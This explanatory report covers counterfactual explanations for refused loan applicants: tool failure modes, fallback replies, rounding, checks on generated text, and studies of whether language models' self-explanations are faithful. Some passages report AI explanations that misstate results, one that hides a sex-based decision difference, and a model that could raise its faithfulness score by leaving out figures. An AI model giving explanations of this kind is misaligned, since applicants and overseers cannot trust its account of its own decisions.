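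Sometimes no one in a group can change a model's decision. Lawless and colleagues examined a Pennsylvania sentencing tool that adds up points for 37 features, including age and gender, and classes people with fewer than 5 points as low-risk. They found two groups, defined by age and gender alone, whose members could never be low-risk, even if every part of their criminal record could change. They needed only the published scoring rules, not personal data. Lenders with linear models could run the same check before launch. Checking past applicants one by one is less reliable. On the home-equity data, it wrongly suggested for 37.4% of the groups tested that everyone in the group could change the decision.

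### What common software returns

DiCE, the program that looks for several varied counterfactuals at once, offers random search as an option. InterpretML's *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.dice_random* shows that this search starts with 1,000 copies of the applicant's case by default and randomizes more and more of their features. If no copy gets the wanted outcome, the program prints a message suggesting "different parameters" and returns an empty result. If it finds only one of three requested counterfactuals, it prints a similar message and returns that one.

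A shared routine in InterpretML's *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.explainer_base* then checks the results and raises an error only if nobody in the batch got a counterfactual. When the search fails, a lender that handles one applicant at a time will therefore get an error, while a lender that processes 500 overnight may get blanks and no warning. The routine raises the same type of error when a value is missing from the application and when the user has ruled out every feature. An interface that translated this type of error as "no change would help" would show that message to someone whose income field was blank.

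DiCE's error message attributes the failure to the configuration and doesn't indicate whether a counterfactual exists. In *Counterfactuals not found for a query point*, the developer maryam-tanha reported getting the message for some versions of a model and asked whether it meant that some cases might have no counterfactual at all. With XGBoost on the home-equity data, Kothari and colleagues found that DiCE returned nothing for 42.7% of refused people. About half of them (21.6% of all those refused) had no available change that would get them approved, and the other half (21.1%) had one that DiCE missed.

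DiCE's genetic search, which breeds new candidates from earlier ones, can instead run forever. It sometimes fills its starting group with random cases, keeping only those that already get the wanted outcome. The loop that does this in InterpretML's *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.dice_genetic* has no limit on attempts, so it never ends if no such case exists. The lender has to set a time limit. The search also rounds its figures after checking that they work, so a counterfactual close to the threshold can become invalid without warning.

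Seldon's *Frequently Asked Questions* for its Alibi library explains that three of the library's counterfactual methods don't work on decision trees or tree ensembles. These methods improve a candidate by following the slope of the model's output, but a tree's output is flat between thresholds, so they have no slope to follow. An empty result from one of these methods on a tree model therefore doesn't show whether a counterfactual exists for the applicant.

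Impossible suggestions that look fine do more harm than empty results. In Kothari and colleagues' tests, DiCE gave such suggestions to between 16.6% and 57.7% of refused people. With XGBoost on the home-equity data, it gave suggestions to 57.3% of refused people, and for 42.1% the suggestion broke a limit. The limits DiCE missed tie several features together, such as account history and age. More than a quarter of people got suggestions that changed five or more features, which makes a broken limit hard to spot by eye.

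An applicant who reads "Kindly check your configuration" may think they made a mistake, though they have no configuration to check. An applicant who acts on an invalid example may spend a year paying off a debt and then be refused again. Before showing an example, the interface should run the model on its figures and check them against every limit. It should also replace any error message with a reply written for applicants, with a separate reply for crashes, because a crash gives no information about the application.

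### Naming the limit that stands in the way

The proof for the loan applicant also shows how to relax their limits. Their best score is 0.2 points short, and dividing 0.2 by each weight gives the smallest relaxation of each limit that would be enough by itself. The table rounds these to practical figures and leaves the other two limits in place.

| Limit | Relaxed to | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Income no higher than £44,000 | £45,000 | 10 |
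| Debt no lower than £10,000 | £9,300 | 10.01 |
| No more time in the job | One more month | 10.13 |

The lender should offer all three, because which is smallest depends on the distance measure, and only the applicant knows whether £44,000 was a firm ceiling or a guess. With a more complicated model, the program can search again with each limit removed and mention only the limits whose removal would help. For instance, the borrower discussed earlier who would be refused even with no debt may have ruled out changes to all three features. Asking them to reconsider only their limit on debt would be pointless.

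People may say "I can't" when they mean "I'd rather not". Budde and colleagues distinguish features a person can't change from those they would find hard to change, and suggest asking people to rank or score the hard ones by difficulty. In their simulations, these preferences worsened results less than firm limits did, although the search still sometimes recommended the changes people least wanted. An interface could ask, "Is that impossible, or just difficult?" before it treats "I can't" as a firm limit.

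The program should ask the user whether to drop a limit, and never drop one without consent. Budde and colleagues warn that standard advice can make obstacles in people's circumstances look like personal failings, and that the people who need it most may have the least time and money to follow it. A user who has said they can't earn more shouldn't have to defend that.

### The remaining fallbacks

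A lender's interface can try its fallbacks in this order: ask for clarification, search longer, offer to relax a limit, show the nearest real case, give a semi-factual, list the main factors, and refer the applicant to a person. It should choose where to start based on the cause of the failure, rather than work through all seven every time.

Asking for clarification helps only if the question or one of the limits was unclear. The program should offer specific choices instead of asking the applicant to rephrase, and switch to buttons if that fails once.

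Searching longer makes sense only if the search stopped without proving that no counterfactual exists. Even then, the program should first do a quick check of past applications. If the model approves any past case within the applicant's limits, that case is a counterfactual the program can show. Finding no such case does not rule out a counterfactual because, as Kothari and colleagues point out, searches limited to recorded cases miss changes that none of those cases illustrate.

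Once the program has proved that no change within the limits would work, every approved past applicant must break at least one limit. The one with £45,000, £15,000 and two years in the job breaks the income cap and the limit on time in the job. This person's figures show the applicant what an approved application looks like, but they offer less practical help than a relaxed limit. A real case is more useful when the only constructed counterfactuals are implausible, because somebody has been in that position. DiCE can supply real cases, and InterpretML's *dice_ml.explainer_interfaces package* describes a method that looks up the nearest recorded ones with the wanted outcome.

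A semi-factual is a statement that a change would have left the decision the same, such as "Even if your income had been £44,000, we would have refused the loan." The program can confirm this by running the model once, so it can safely give a semi-factual even when the search for a counterfactual runs out of time.

This answer can mislead by what it leaves out. It covers an income of £44,000 with nothing else changed, which scores 6.8, but not what happens if the applicant also pays off some debt. The applicant might also conclude that income doesn't matter, although £1,000 more would be enough if the debt were £10,000. The better version describes the best case within the limits: "Even with an income of £44,000 and a debt of £10,000, you would have scored 9.8." Since the score only rises with income and only falls with debt, it also covers every smaller change. With a model whose output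 can go up and down, refusal at £44,000 doesn't rule out approval at £42,000, so the program has to check the whole range.

Alibi can generate a related statement called an anchor, a set of feature values that keeps the decision the same, with high probability, however the other features vary. If the set is empty, Seldon explains, the decision almost never changes whatever the method alters. An empty anchor therefore suggests that a counterfactual will be hard to find, though a developer could easily mistake it for a failure. It isn't proof, because the method tests only a sample of changes, and empty anchors are also typical of data in which one outcome is much more common than the other.

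These logical arguments for semi-factuals don't settle whether a refused applicant finds "even if" informative or just discouraging, so a lender should test the wording with applicants before relying on it. Until then, it is sensible to follow a semi-factual with a change that would have worked, if there is one.

An interface can always show the main factors, which for the loan model are the points for each feature. Ustun and colleagues object that such explanations don't reveal which changes would produce the wanted result, and someone who has asked what to change has probably seen the points already. But the points matter most to a person for whom no change would work, because the remaining possibility is that one of the figures is wrong.

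Referral to a person comes last in the order, but the referral link should appear in every reply, whether or not the law gives the applicant a right to a review. When the only obstacle is age or another feature the applicant can't change, the referral should come first, since no further searching will help. The reviewer should receive the applicant's limits and the search result so that the applicant doesn't have to repeat them. The lender should also count the cases where no counterfactual is found, because a model that leaves many applicants with no option may need a different feature, as the model with the permanent default record did.

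### Model replies

These replies use the loan example. The one about time applies to a larger model, and the one about age applies to the formula that subtracts a point for applicants under 30.

| Cause | Reply |
|---|---|
| The program didn't understand the question | "We're not sure what you're asking. Do you want to know why we refused the loan, or what would change the decision?" |
| The search ran out of time | "We haven't found a change that would get you the loan, but we haven't checked every possibility. We can keep looking and email you the result." |
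| Nothing within the user's limits would work | "Nothing within the limits you gave would be enough. Even with an income of £44,000 and a debt of £10,000, you would score 9.8, and you need 10. An income of £45,000, a debt of £9,300 or one more month in the job would make up the difference. Is any of those possible?" |
| Only a protected or fixed feature would change the result | "With the same figures, we would have approved someone aged 30 or over. Our model takes a point off for younger applicants, and you can't change that. You can ask a member of staff to review the decision." |
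| Only implausible changes would work | "The only change that would be enough is an income of £60,000 with the same debt and the same time in the job. Very few of our applicants are in that position. Would you like to see the figures of a real applicant who got the loan?" |
| The program has already given every answer | "You have now seen every combination that would work without more time in the job: a higher income, a lower debt, or some of each. If you tell us one figure, we can work out the other." |
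| The software failed | "Something went wrong on our side, so we couldn't look for changes. This doesn't affect your application. Please try again, or ask a member of staff." |

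## Putting the result into words

A successful search returns figures, which for the loan applicant might be an income of 4, a debt of 2, 2 years in the job and the label "approved". The interface still has to turn them into a reply that the applicant can follow and that is true of the model. An applicant who can't see the model can't tell when a well-written reply is wrong.

### From figures to a sentence

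Here is a bad reply based on a correct result:

> "Your application was unsuccessful because you haven't been in your job long enough. Stay another year and you will get the loan."

And here is a better one:

> "We refused your loan application. It scored 6 points and needed 10. Our model would have approved it if you had spent 2 years in your current job instead of 1, or if you had owed £6,600 instead of £20,000. Either change alone would have been enough, with the same income. We will assess any new application on the figures you give us then."

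The bad reply reads well, and two years in the job would bring 10 points, but it presents one of three possible changes as the reason for the refusal. It gives no figures, so the applicant can't spot a mistake in the lender's records. It also leaves out the condition that income and debt stay the same. If the applicant stays another year and borrows another £5,000, the score is 8 − 7.5 + 8 = 8.5, and the lender will refuse again.

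The better reply names the fact (refusal) and the foil (approval), and gives the old and new value of each feature it mentions. It uses "if you had" because the program has calculated what the model would have done with a different application, rather than made a forecast. It avoids "you can" because a counterfactual that resembles past cases may still be out of this applicant's reach, as *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) points out.

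A reply has to mention every feature that a counterfactual changes. An income of £45,000 and a debt of £10,000 together score 10, but an applicant who hears only about the income, and changes only that, would score 7. Separate counterfactuals need an "or" between them. "Earn more, owe less and stay longer in your job" turns three alternatives into one demand that is much harder to meet.

Readers will probably take the first change on the list as the recommended one, so the order matters. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested which changes people prefer after an imaginary loan refusal. In a pilot, 20 crowd workers chose between pairs of counterfactuals. In each pair, one was closer to the applicant's original profile by unweighted distance, and the other was closer when the researchers weighted each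 feature by how hard they thought it was to change. The workers picked the weighted option only 36% of the time, so the researchers' weights predicted their choices less well than using no weights.

The researchers then interviewed 41 people twice. They used 25 choices from the first interview to estimate how hard each person found each kind of change. In the second interview, participants preferred counterfactuals that suited their own estimates over ones that were nearer by unweighted distance 80.2% of the time. Participants also had limits on what they could change, and one said that raising their income by more than 20% would mean changing jobs. The study measured preferences, not understanding, and nobody had a real loan at stake. Still, it suggests that no single order of changes suits everyone. A lender can't ask each refused applicant 25 questions, but it can present the changes as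 equal alternatives and let the applicant rule some out.

### Rounding

Models often store features in units that people don't use in conversation, so the program has to convert a debt of 0.66667 back into pounds. Rounding can turn an approval into a refusal, as in the earlier example of £6,667. Rounding that debt to the nearest hundred or thousand pounds makes the shortfall bigger.

| Debt in the reply | How the program rounded it | Score | Decision |
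|---|---|---|---|
| £6,667 | To the nearest pound | 9.9999 | Refused |
| £6,700 | To the nearest £100 | 9.99 | Refused |
| £7,000 | To the nearest £1,000 | 9.9 | Refused |
| £6,600 | Down to a multiple of £100 | 10.02 | Approved |
| £6,000 | Down to a multiple of £1,000 | 10.2 | Approved |

An applicant who reads "a debt of £7,000" could pay off £13,000, reapply, and miss approval by a tenth of a point. Rounding down to £6,000 avoids this but makes the applicant pay off £667 more than necessary, so £6,600 is the better figure. The reply should also avoid "about £6,600", because some readers will treat £6,700 as close enough.

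With this formula, it is safe to round debt down and to round income and time in the job up. A more complicated model may have no safe direction, so the program has to run the model again on the rounded case and check the whole range before it writes "or less" or "or more".

*DECE* (2020), a tool for exploring models through counterfactuals, repairs rounding errors automatically. It rounds each value to a sensible unit, such as a whole number of pregnancies, and checks whether the counterfactual is still valid. If not, it adjusts the most influential feature by at least one unit, repeating this until the counterfactual is valid or it reaches a step limit. In the loan example, that feature could be time in the job, so the program might keep the debt at £7,000 and add a month. This scores 10.23 but introduces a change the applicant may have ruled out. A lender should limit the repair to the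 feature it rounded.

Rounding may matter less to readers than designers expect. Choudhury and colleagues showed 41 participants pairs such as incomes of $5,257.29 and $5,500. Participants chose the rounded version 50.6% of the time and the exact one 49.3%, and explained their choices by how achievable the change was. One preferred "better numbers rather than nicer looking numbers". A lender therefore has little reason to risk an invalid reply to give a round number.

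### Templates and generated text

A template is a sentence with gaps, such as "We would have approved your application if your [feature] had been [new value] instead of [old value]." The program copies the figures into the gaps, so they can't change. The result can be stiff, as in "if your years in current job had been 2 instead of 1". Stepin, Catalá and colleagues (2019), in *Paving the way towards counterfactual generation in argumentative conversational agents*, note that templates always produce grammatical sentences but take a lot of expert labour to build and maintain. A lender with three features only has to write a natural phrase for each one, but a model with 200 features and a chat window that accepts any question requires far more work.

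A language model can put any result into words and fit the reply to the conversation, but it can also change the content. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examines texts generated from the output of SHAP, a widely used method for computing feature importances. It describes how a language model might reverse the direction of an influence that seems counterintuitive, or alter a person's figures to match what would be expected. The study also counts mentions of protected attributes. The researchers had left these out of the prediction model, so any mention must come from the language model. In the loan example, this would happen if a reply mentioned the applicant's age, which the formula doesn't use.

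Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in a workshop paper, *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*. They took 20 exchanges from an earlier study in which people had asked a chatbot about loan approvals and diabetes risk. The chatbot's original replies came from templates, and the researchers had a GPT model write an alternative to each from the same information. Nine AI experts and 11 lay people rated both versions, although not everyone rated every exchange.

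| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Experts, template | Experts, generated | Lay people, template | Lay people, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the dialogue | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Believable | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Useful | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factually correct | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Factually correct, counterfactuals only | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |

Experts and lay people both found the generated replies more fluent and more useful than the templates. Experts found them less correct, while lay people rated them slightly more correct, though that small difference could easily be due to chance. The templates were rather technical, which probably widened the gap in fluency.

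The correctness ratings are a poor guide to how many errors the replies contained, because agreement between raters was close to chance, even among the three most consistent raters in each group. But the researchers' own reading of the replies supports the experts. Some generated counterfactuals added assumptions or lost a condition, as the bad loan reply does with "and everything else stays the same". Lay raters missed these errors or minded them less, even though the questionnaire showed them the original explanation, which a refused applicant would not have.

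Experts gave their lowest correctness rating, 2.35, to generated replies about feature importances. The GPT model had been given a description of a bar chart whose axis the researchers had flipped to help lay readers, but it sometimes reverted to treating blue bars as negative. A lender that uses a language model should therefore give it plain statements, such as "debt lowered the score by 6 points", rather than a chart to interpret.

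Readers may also gain confidence from uninformative text. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, asked language models standing in for human readers to judge how large the error would be in a forecast of a household's electricity use. Without an explanation, the judges were right 45.0% of the time and rated their confidence at 3.81 out of 5. Accuracy rose to 47.9% and confidence to 3.95 when they were given an explanation. With an explanation written for a different week, the figures were 45.8% and 3.90. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, and those in confidence are small.

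Explanations had a larger effect when Lukassen and colleagues gave the forecaster distorted data. The judges recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without an explanation, but only 15% with one. The generated text had made the strange inputs sound normal. Human readers might react differently, but the researchers' advice to show a separate warning about unusual input before the explanation is sensible either way.

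### What SimXAI's faithfulness figures measure

SimXAI uses a language model to word its replies, so its developers checked whether the replies accurately reported what the explanation functions returned. They wrote function outputs by hand for 71 questions, had the system reply, and judged whether each reply was faithful. Replies were faithful in 93.6% of sentiment analysis cases and 91.5% of heart rate cases. If these rates held for a lender with 1,000 such conversations a month, 64 to 85 applicants would get a reply that misreported the result.

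This kind of faithfulness means that the reply matches what the software returned, which may differ from what the model computes. If the search function rounds too coarsely and returns "a debt of £7,000", a reply that repeats £7,000 is faithful to the output but wrong about the lender's decision. The outputs in the test were written by hand, so the test did not involve a working explanation method. *SimXAI* acknowledges that a reply can be faithful to an output that is incomplete or misleading.

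### Three drafts and a refiner

In *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation*, Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues (2025) tried to make small language models reliable enough to describe counterfactuals. Small models are cheaper, and an operator can run them on its own computers without sending customers' data elsewhere.

The researchers had a "teacher", a language model with 32 billion parameters, write explanations of pairs of original cases and counterfactuals. They trained a small model, the drafter, to imitate these explanations. The drafter then wrote three explanations of each case, the teacher merged them into one, and the researchers trained another small model, the refiner, on the merged versions. After training, the teacher is no longer needed, because the drafter writes three explanations and the refiner combines them.

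In one example, a model predicts that a divorced 33-year-old white man in a blue-collar job earns $50,000 or less. The counterfactual makes him married, gives him a white-collar job and changes his race to "Other". One draft attributed the new prediction partly to "older age", although his age hadn't changed. The refiner detected this error and left it out.

To measure accuracy, the researchers had the models attach a machine-readable list of each feature's old and new values. Average feature faithfulness is the share of features that the list gets right. Perfect feature faithfulness is the share of explanations whose list has no mistakes. Target faithfulness is the share of explanations that give both predictions correctly. The table shows perfect feature faithfulness on census records and on data about who survived the *Titanic*.

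| System, with parameters | Census records | *Titanic* |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (32 billion) | 86.5% | 59.0% |
| Drafter alone (0.5 billion) | 48.5% | 74.0% |
| Drafter (0.5 billion) and refiner (3 billion) | 98.0% | 78.0% |
| Drafter alone (3 billion) | 98.8% | 62.5% |
| Drafter (3 billion) and refiner (3 billion) | 99.5% | 73.7% |

On the census records, refining doubled the smallest drafter's score, but the 3-billion-parameter model did just as well with a single unrefined draft, so most of the gain there seems to come from using a larger trained model. On the *Titanic* data, refining helped both drafters, but more than a fifth of the lists still contained a mistake. When a weak refiner, the 0.5-billion-parameter model, merged its own kind of drafts, the *Titanic* score fell from 74.0% to 24.3%.

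These scores apply to the list, not to the paragraph that a user would read. Giorgi and colleagues reasonably assume that a model that gets the list wrong will also get the paragraph wrong, but a correct list doesn't guarantee a correct paragraph. Their instructions also ask the language model to use background knowledge to justify each feature's effect, which encourages guessing. For example, while merging the drafts about the 33-year-old, the refiner wrote that the change of race might have had a slight positive effect. Changing his race back to "White" and running the classifier again would have shown whether the change mattered.

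Fifteen people rated the explanations for clarity. The drafter and refiner together averaged 4.0 to 4.6 out of 5 across five questions, about the same as the teacher, while the smallest drafter alone averaged 2.9 to 3.2. These ratings don't show whether the explanations were correct. The combined system took about 12 seconds per explanation, compared with 20 for the teacher, and used 62% less energy. A template takes almost no time, so a lender would accept the wait only if it valued the more natural wording.

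### Turning counterfactuals into advice

"Lower your body mass index to 24" accurately describes some counterfactuals but doesn't give a patient much help. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) presents a chatbot that turns counterfactuals into practical steps. A neural network estimates a person's risk of heart disease from health records, DiCE searches for changes that would lower the estimate, and a GPT-4 model explains these changes and answers follow-up questions.

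The researchers let DiCE change only features that patients can influence, and they used another program to screen users' messages for harmful content and attempts to manipulate the chatbot. They recommend using fixed rules to remove perverse suggestions, such as telling an overweight young patient to exercise less, and also having a language model check whether the advice is practical.

Thirty-four people tried the chatbot while playing a patient. Of these, 28 correctly identified what was behind the risk score, 32 found a way to lower it, and 30 worked out the effect of a given change. Each task took two or three minutes. The 20 participants who had used chatbots before scored about 19% higher than the 14 novices. They also asked more follow-up questions, and 65% of them used the accompanying charts to check the advice, compared with 29% of the novices. Novices trusted the chatbot about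 as much as the others did. Bhattacharya and colleagues suspect that the novices relied on it too readily, but they didn't test this by giving anyone wrong advice.

No group received the plain counterfactuals, so the study can't show that the chatbot's wording helped. Participants also had the charts, which may explain some of their success. The researchers saw no invented content in the conversations, which is encouraging, but there were only a small number of sessions.

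The larger difficulty is that advice goes beyond the counterfactual. The program can verify that a lower body mass index would reduce the model's risk score, but not that a particular exercise plan would reduce this patient's weight, or that the patient's heart would benefit as much as the score suggests. If the lender's chatbot adds "Pay off your credit card first, because the interest is highest", that may be good advice, but nothing in the loan model supports it. An interface should keep advice visibly separate from the calculated result, so that users don't think both came from the model.

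### Checking the text before sending it

Software can check the figures in a generated reply. *How good is my story?* (2024) describes the basic method for texts about feature importances. Another language model reads the text and extracts, for each feature, its value, its rank and whether it pushed the prediction up or down. Ordinary code then compares these with the true ones. For counterfactuals, the lender can go further and run the model:

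1. Extract every change the text mentions, with the old and new values and the outcome it names. The extracting program should see only the text, so that it can't copy the right answer from elsewhere.
2. Compare the old values with the application, and the new ones with what the search returned.
3. Apply the changes to the application, leave everything else as it was, and run the same version of the model that made the decision.
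4. Reject the text if the decision doesn't change to the outcome it names.
5. Undo each change separately and run the model again. If the decision stays the same without a change, the text has included a change that wasn't needed.
6. After a rejection, let the language model try once more, then fall back on a template.

Suppose the search returned a debt of £6,600. The table shows how the routine would treat six possible replies.

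| Change in the reply | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Debt of £6,600 | 10.02 | Accept |
| Debt of £7,000 | 9.9 | Reject, because the decision doesn't change |
| Debt of £6,000 | 10.2 | Reject, because it differs from the search result and asks for too much |
| Debt of £6,600 and income of £41,000 | 10.22 | Reject, because the extra income isn't needed |
| "A much lower debt" | None | Reject, because there is no figure to test |
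| Debt of £6,600, "which matters more at your age" | 10.02 | Reject, because the model doesn't use age |

Checking the figure only against the search result would not be enough, since £7,000 would pass if the search had returned it. If the only check were running the model, £6,000 would pass.

A badly designed check can also miss vague wording. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses an extracting program to correct texts over several rounds. When a text has only a word like "many" instead of a number, the program may record no value, and the scoring formula counts a missing value as correct. A language model could therefore improve its score by leaving out figures. The remark about age also needs a separate instruction, because a program that looks only for the predictive model's features won't report any others.

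A language model that judges whether replies are faithful would have to catch the bad ones to be a useful replacement for all this, and overall agreement with human judgments doesn't measure that. SimXAI's developers tried such a model, and it agreed with people about 90% of the time. But people had found more than 91% of the replies faithful, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed about as often.

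The extracting program can also make mistakes. If it misreads a correct reply, the applicant gets a template, which does little harm. If it reads an incorrect "£7,000" as the correct "£6,600", the applicant gets the wrong figure. The lender can reduce this risk by having the language model leave gaps for the figures and filling them in with ordinary code. This leaves fewer chances for extraction errors, though the lender still has to check the surrounding words for invented reasons and promises. With only three features, it would be simpler to have the language model draft a few dozen templates once and have a member of staff approve them.

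## When the decision was made by a language model

A lender could drop the points formula and have a language model read each application and decide. Suppose the applicant writes, "I earn £40,000 a year, owe £20,000 and have been in my current job for one year," and the model returns "refused". The lender has no points or threshold to cite. The applicant can ask the model what would have changed the outcome, and it will almost always produce a fluent answer, even though no software has searched for a change that would have reversed the decision.

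Text also changes what "nearest" means. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance between two texts by counting the edits that turn one into the other and dividing by the length of the longer text. By that measure, a tenfold rise in income from "£40,000" to "£400,000" is a nearer counterfactual than a change from "one year" to "two years", because the first adds one zero and the second changes two words. The study also compares the texts' meanings, which works well for film reviews. For an application made up of figures, the lender would do better to measure distance on the figures, as before.

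Researchers were late to study counterfactual explanations of language models. *Explaining the Road Not Taken* (Shen and Huang, 2021) surveyed 218 studies on explaining language-processing systems and found only three that dealt with counterfactuals. InterroLang, the chat system for text models mentioned earlier, used a separate program to rewrite the user's text, but that program often failed to find a version that got a different label (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, *INTERROLANG*). The ten students who tried the system found counterfactuals the least helpful of its 18 kinds of response. Asking the model that made the decision for its own counterfactual avoids the extra program, but the answer may be false.

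### The rerun test

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, proposed checking such answers against the model's own behaviour. The check has three steps:

1. Give the model the application and record its decision.
2. Ask it for a small edit to the application that would lead it to the other decision.
3. Open a new session, give the model only the edited application with the original instructions, and see whether the decision flips.

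A counterfactual is tested against the model's own answers, whether or not they are correct. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) gives an example in which a model correctly answers 16 to a sum about a box of sweets. The researchers then ask it to revise the sum so that its answer would be 25. The correct answer to the revised sum is 22, but in a new session the model answers 26. The counterfactual fails because the model did not answer 25, regardless of the correct answer.

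The counterfactual has to be tested in a new session. In one of their tests, models predicted from census descriptions whether a person earned more than $50,000. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave the intended answer for 67% of its own counterfactuals in a new session, and for 99% when the earlier conversation was still in view. The 67% is the relevant figure for an applicant, whose next application will be judged without that conversation. The conversation does no harm in the second step, when the model writes the edit. Kalyvas and colleagues got the highest flip rates in 12 of 20 comparisons when the model could see its original decision during that step.

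### Edits that flip the decision and edits that are small

An edit can flip a model's decision without being the smallest edit that would. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) measured both properties on three tasks small enough to list every possible case. In one, models guessed whether a person's income was above $50,000 from their age and education, which have 1,920 possible combinations. In the other two, they guessed whether a house cost more than $1.5 million and whether a patient had heart disease. The researchers recorded each model's decision on every case, so they knew the nearest counterfactual to each one.

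They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with two requests. The first asked only for a revised case that would get the other answer. The second asked for the smallest such change and explained how to measure it. Distance is the average change across the features, each measured as a share of its full range, so the two most extreme cases are 1 apart. The table averages the seven models' results. "Overshoot" is how much farther the model's counterfactual was from the original case than the nearest one, counting only the model's counterfactuals that flipped the decision.

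| Task | Plain request: flipped | Plain request: overshoot | Smallest change: flipped | Smallest change: overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House price | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When asked simply for a counterfactual, the models usually flipped the decision but changed far more than they needed to. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it returned the largest house the task allowed, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. When asked for the smallest change that would flip the decision, the models usually changed too little to flip it. No model found the exact nearest counterfactual more than 32% of the time on any task.

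Suppose the lender's language model decides exactly as the points formula did. In reply to the plain request, it might suggest an income of £90,000, no debt and five years in the job. That scores 38, so it is valid, but it reveals almost nothing about why the applicant was refused. In reply to the other request, it might suggest an income of £45,000. That scores 7, so the applicant would be refused again. The second reply is more dangerous because it sounds like useful, achievable advice.

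Mayne and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the failures. Rewording each request 20 ways made little difference. The decisions were also fairly stable. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times, 91.4% of one model's failed counterfactuals failed every time. Arithmetic was not the obstacle either, since o3 correctly picked the closest of four cases in all 1,000 trials.

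The likelier cause is that the models did not try to predict their own decisions. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the reasoning texts that a DeepSeek model wrote before answering, and found that it treated the decision as if another system had made it. Instructing it to imagine seeing each revised case for the first time raised its flip rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. They suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate session.

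### Whether larger models solve the problem

Kalyvas and colleagues ran the same three steps on ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The two tasks were to label film reviews positive or negative and to judge whether a statement follows from a short text. Across all settings, the rank correlation between a model's size and its flip rate was 0.87, where 1 would mean that larger models always had higher flip rates. The table shows the Qwen models' flip rates with the simplest prompt.

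| Parameters | Film reviews | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 17% | 53% |
| 3 billion | 22% | 55% |
| 7 billion | 65% | 80% |
| 14 billion | 81% | 84% |
| 32 billion | 92% | 95% |
| 72 billion | 94% | 94% |

Much of the correlation comes from very small models that could hardly do the task. Kalyvas and colleagues estimate that each doubling in model size adds about 12 percentage points, but in this table the last doubling adds 2 points on one task and subtracts 1 on the other. Even at 94%, about one reply in 17 would be false.

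The rates also look far better than those of Mayne and colleagues, who got flips from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only 10% to 25% of the time when they asked for the smallest change. The tasks probably explain the difference. In the example that accompanies Kalyvas and colleagues' prompts, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". A model can write that edit without knowing where the threshold lies. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit was to the original, but not whether a smaller one would have worked. A loan application is more like the house-price task, because the useful answer is a figure just past the threshold.

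Prompting can also make an explanation look better without making it truer. When Kalyvas and colleagues had the models first list the words behind a decision and then change only those words, the edits were usually smaller and matched the words human annotators had marked, but they did not flip the decision more reliably.

Much stronger models have come out since both studies. The nearest evidence on newer models comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It studied ordinary explanations, not counterfactuals. Five other models predicted what the explained model would decide in a similar case, with and without its explanation. On average, each model's explanations made the predictions more accurate, and the best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.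 But for the newer commercial models listed, between 5.8% and 8.8% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, and those models showed no clear trend with size.

A language model's explanation can hide the effect of a person's sex on its decision, as one from GPT-5.2 shows. In one scenario, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that it should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Similarly, a language model could refuse a loan "because of the short time in the job" and approve the same application from someone of another sex. Only running the application again with the sex changed would reveal the difference.

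Training helps somewhat. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained two small models on constructed explanations that were more likely to pass the rerun test, in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. For the larger model, the share of one-word counterfactuals that flipped its judgment of a tweet's sentiment rose from 30% to 60%. On another task, the share fell from 24% to 19%.

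A larger model may therefore give a good counterfactual more often, but an operator can't assume from these results that any particular counterfactual is good. The newest models may do much better than those tested. An operator can check by running the test on its own applications.

### Open-ended answers and agents

The rerun test needs a fixed list of outcomes so that a program can tell whether the decision flipped. If the lender's model writes a letter of advice instead, every rerun will produce different words. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, solve this by naming a behaviour and counting how often it occurs. In one case, a Gemma model explained a piece of computer code and stated the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 replies. The names of the code's two inputs, "max" and "min", had caused the mistake, which appeared in only 1 of 30 replies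 after they were renamed "a" and "b".

The applicant might ask, "Why did you tell me to pay off debt and not to apply for a smaller loan?" The foil is now any reply that recommends a smaller loan. The lender could generate 30 replies to the original application and 30 to an edited one, and have a program count how many in each set recommend a smaller loan. If the count rises from 2 to 24, the edit is a counterfactual in the looser sense that it makes the foil much more likely. Karvonen and colleagues count a shift of at least 50 percentage points as a real change and a shift of at most 15 as no change.

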